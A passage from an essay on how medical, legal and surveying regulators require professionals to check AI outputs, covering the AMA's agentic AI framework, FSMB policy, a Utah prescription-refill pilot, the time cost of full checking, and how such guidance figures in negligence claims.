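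The AMA published a framework on 13 October 2026 for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks instead of only advising a doctor. The framework does not set requirements, but a legal summary co-written by Kallur lists its four questions: what the AI does, what evidence supports it, what it may do and under what oversight, and who is accountable. The review should be more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. The central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", so oversight can change as evidence accumulates.

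This is a noticeable change of emphasis from June, when the AMA adopted policies under which AI should assist and not make decisions autonomously. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that delegates also told the organisation to seek laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work at the direction of the treating physician. The two positions are compatible because a doctor can direct a tool without checking each result. But if an AI system can gain more authority through evidence, the AMA will eventually have to decide whether a system with an excellent record still needs a treating physician to direct it.

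Utah is testing a gradual reduction in checking. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a pilot in which AI authorises refills of existing prescriptions for stable adults but cannot start a drug or change a dose. A licensed prescriber initially reviews each refill before it reaches the patient, then reviews refills afterwards in later phases. By the same 3/n calculation, 300 correct refills in a row would still allow an error rate of nearly 1%, so the state should want several thousand before it relaxes the check.

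The FSMB may soon have to address such systems too. In early October 2026, it convened a working group on AI that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no direct supervision, according to *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, a newsletter from the health policy organisation KFF. The recommendations will not bind the boards. On 12 November, the AMA and the FSMB released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability, according to a press release reposted by cfelixcpa (2026) as *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*.

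### Understanding the tool and staying responsible

Several of these bodies also expect professionals to understand the tool. The ABA asks lawyers for a reasonable understanding of the tool's abilities and limits, not expertise. The FSMB goes further and expects doctors to know about a tool's design and training data. Even if nobody can follow the algorithm step by step, the FSMB says the doctor should offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its answer.

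That last demand may do little good, because a doctor can invent a plausible explanation for an output she doesn't understand. Training is useful but not enough either. The physicians in Pakistan who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had all completed 20 hours of AI training.

Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) mostly relies on its general standards to govern doctors' use of AI. Doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make when they use it. *Good medical practice*, the GMC's core guidance, requires them to assess a patient's condition adequately and to prescribe only if they know enough about the patient's health. A doctor who seriously or persistently breaches the standards can lose her registration. The standards don't specify whether a radiologist should read a scan before she sees the AI's flag, or how long she should spend on the scan afterwards.

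| Rule | Main demand | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| *Ayinde* | Check all AI legal research against authoritative sources | Yes, in England and Wales |
| Eastern District of Texas | Review and verify all computer-generated content | Yes, in that court |
| FSMB policy | Apply judgment to every output, and understand the tool | Only where a state board adopts it |
| ABA Opinion 512 | Check according to the tool and the task | No, but it interprets rules that most states have adapted |
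| RICS standard | Assess outputs that matter, and sample those produced in bulk | Yes, for its members and the firms it regulates |
| AMA agentic framework | Match evidence and oversight to the harm a failure could do | No |
| GMC guidance | Remain responsible, and meet the general standards of practice | Yes, for doctors in the UK |

None of these rules requires the professional to form her own view before she sees the AI's answer.

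### Looking up a citation and making a diagnosis

Seeing the AI's output before checking a citation hardly matters. A lawyer may fully expect a case to exist because the AI cited it, but her expectation can't change what a database search finds. A paralegal or a simple program can do the search.

If a rule requires a radiologist to "verify" an AI's flag of a possible bleed, she has to make the diagnosis again with the AI's answer already in her mind. She can't look up the correct answer in a database. She can compare the scan with an earlier one or ask a colleague, but someone still has to interpret the image. Later scans may reveal the answer too late to help the patient.

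Surveyors can look up the sale price of the house next door, but no record gives the correct value of the house they are inspecting. Lawyers face a similar problem when they decide whether a real case supports their argument. Checking the AI's citations also won't reveal a case it left out. Opinion 512 lists a failure to include controlling authority among the errors lawyers must correct before filing, and they can discover that omission only by doing their own research.

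For many medical uses of AI, checking the output is more like looking up a citation. AMA (2026) found that 81% of American physicians now use AI in their work, most commonly to summarise research and document care. A doctor can compare a summary with the original paper, or a drug dose in an AI-written note with the prescription. These checks matter because poor record-keeping was the basis for 6% of disciplinary actions by American medical boards from 2015 to 2019, according to the FSMB. But omissions are hard to catch here too. If the patient mentioned chest pain and the AI left it out, every sentence in the note may still be accurate, so the doctor has to remember the conversation or listen to a recording to notice the omission.

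A professional body should distinguish tasks that can be checked against an outside source from tasks that can only be checked by another judgment, rather than using the word "verify" for both. It can require a check against the source for the first kind. For the second, it should decide which cases deserve an unaided first read or a second reader, and require that instead.

### What full checking costs

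Suppose an AI tool saves a professional 30 minutes each time she uses it, a full check takes 25 minutes, and she finds an error once in every 20 uses. Over those 20 uses, the tool saves 600 minutes and checking takes 500. Her net saving is 100 minutes, or five per use, minus the time she spends correcting the error.

Finding that one error has taken eight hours and 20 minutes. A full check every time is worthwhile if an undetected error would do more harm, on average, than losing 500 minutes of her work:

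harm of an undetected error > 25 minutes ÷ (1/20) = 500 minutes

At £200 an hour, that is about £1,667. A false citation in a court document easily meets the test. In *Ayinde*, an earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the other side's costs, even before the referrals to their regulators. An error in an internal summary that would take an hour to fix later falls well short of it.

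Checking need not be all or nothing. Suppose that ten minutes spent on the most important points would find 80% of the errors.

| Policy, over 20 uses | Time spent checking | Errors found | Time still saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 minutes | 0 | 600 minutes |
| Full check of a random fifth | 100 minutes | 0.2 | 500 minutes |
| Ten-minute check every time | 200 minutes | 0.8 | 400 minutes |
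| Full check every time | 500 minutes | 1 | 100 minutes |

The ten-minute check finds one error per 250 minutes of checking. Extending it to a full check takes another 300 minutes and finds only 0.2 more errors, or 25 hours per additional error. That much time may be justified for a surgical plan, but it is far too much for meeting minutes. Checking the random fifth finds few errors and is mainly useful for estimating how often the tool goes wrong.

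A rule that requires full checking every time therefore removes five-sixths of the time saving, whatever the stakes. If the check took 31 minutes, using the tool would be slower than doing the work by hand. Some professionals would sensibly stop using it. Others work for employers who bought the tool to save time and have already given them more cases, so they would be tempted to skip the check and sign as if they had done it. Even a conscientious checker's attention will probably drift, because she finds nothing wrong in 19 uses out of 20.

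The figure of one in 20 also depends on how carefully she checks. If she catches 80% of errors, the tool actually makes one in every 16 uses. If she becomes complacent and catches only 20%, she will find one error in every 80 uses and may conclude that the tool has improved. A firm can test for this by planting known errors in drafts, as a hospital can with old scans.

In diagnosis, a full independent check requires a clinician to read the scan as she would without AI. The AI then saves no time, so it is worth using only if it makes the final diagnosis more accurate.

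### How guidance becomes evidence

In a negligence claim, a professional body's rule is evidence of what a competent professional would have done, but it does not usually decide the claim by itself. In *Midland Bank v Hett, Stubbs & Kemp* (1979), a claim against solicitors, the High Court accepted that judges should hear evidence of a standard laid down by a professional institute. The UK Supreme Court drew on GMC guidance when it decided *Montgomery*. In its standards, RICS warns surveyors that judges are likely to take the standards into account.

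Opposing experts will argue about whether a verification rule applies to the task in question and whether competent colleagues follow it. A binding rule usually carries more weight than a suggestion.

Guidance can also be wrong for a particular patient. In Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board (2019), a man argued that NICE guidance advised against the keyhole surgery his surgeon had performed on his knee. The High Court upheld the dismissal of his claim. Departing from guidance may call for an explanation, but it does not prove negligence.

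American courts take a broadly similar approach. An expert normally has to connect a medical guideline to the standard of care before a jury can use it. Under the ABA's model rules, breaking a rule should not in itself create a claim against a lawyer, but it may be evidence that she fell below the applicable standard. Kung told Payne that the standard of care is central to how boards oversee licences and to malpractice cases, so a board's policy on AI is likely to come up in court even though the FSMB wrote it for regulators.

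Jesse Ehrenfeld, president of the American Medical Association (AMA) in 2024, complained that the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) had created a new duty and made the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools, according to Payne. The AMA prefers shared liability, and has since adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for doctors who decline AI advice (NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*). Ehrenfeld overstates how new the duty is, because doctors already had to use their judgment about every test result. He is right that the FSMB policy concentrates on the person with the least control over which tool the hospital buys. The policy also recommends that hospitals train their doctors, give them performance reports on each tool and review the tools regularly. A radiologist whose hospital did none of this could cite the FSMB policy in her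 defence.

### A professional who checked and disagreed

Verification rules can help a professional who rejects AI advice, because they are based on the premise that the advice may be wrong. For example, a solicitor's AI tool tells her that an old case defeats her client's claim. She reads the full judgment, concludes that the case concerned a different kind of contract, and writes down why. The claim goes ahead and fails because the judge reads the case as the AI did. If the client sues her, she can show that she did what *Ayinde* requires, and an expert can testify that her interpretation was reasonable. She may still lose if the judgment plainly contradicts that interpretation.

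The radiologist who compared the faint band with last year's scan, recorded her reasons and advised a repeat scan is in a similar position under the FSMB policy. Her lawyer would want the jury to see that record. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told Payne that a doctor's lawyer would hate to have her admit under cross-examination that she had ignored several alerts that could have saved the patient. If she has documented her check, she can answer that she looked at the alert and had a reason to reject it.

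However, one sentence in the FSMB policy could hurt her. It advises that a doctor's reason for disagreeing with AI should generally be that following the recommendation would not uphold the standard of care. The surgeon who recommended physiotherapy when the software recommended an operation can't honestly give that reason, because both treatments were acceptable. His patient's lawyer could argue that he had no proper reason to disagree.

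The surgeon can fairly reply that the policy is voluntary, that the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and that the law lets a doctor choose between reasonable treatments, but he should not need these defenses. The FSMB could fix the problem by accepting any reason that would justify the same choice if no AI were involved, and its new working group is an obvious place to start.

### When ordinary practice breaks the rule

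An unrealistic rule creates a worse problem, because nearly everyone breaks it and only those whose patients come to harm have to explain why. Suppose a hospital requires doctors to compare every AI-written note with the recording of the visit. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and needs ten minutes for each comparison would spend three hours and 20 minutes a day on this, so she and all her colleagues skim the notes instead. One day she misses a wrong dose, another doctor relies on the note, and the patient is badly hurt.

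The patient's lawyer only has to read out the rule and ask the clinician whether she followed it. If she admits that she never does, she sounds reckless, even though she has worked as carefully as everyone else in the department.

In England, she could call other doctors to testify that they skim too, which would help but might not be enough. In Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master (1984), a Hong Kong solicitor completing a property purchase followed the usual local practice of handing over his client's money before receiving the documents. The seller's solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal, still found the firm negligent because the risk was foreseeable and the firm could easily have avoided it.

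The doctor can distinguish that case because three hours of checking a day is not an easy precaution. Her answer would be much weaker if a 30-second look at the drug doses would have caught the error. A court should ask about that shorter check rather than whether she obeyed an impossible rule. The hospital should also have to explain why it wrote the rule and then gave her 20 patients. The claim still fails on causation if the check she skipped would probably not have revealed the mistake.

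Professional bodies can avoid most of this trouble by measuring how long a check takes before they require it. For AI-written notes, a rule might require doctors to check every drug, dose, allergy and follow-up date, and require the hospital to compare a random sample of notes with the recordings. A doctor could do her part in a minute or two. Her compliance would be useful evidence in a negligence review, but she would have trouble blaming her workload if she skipped the check.
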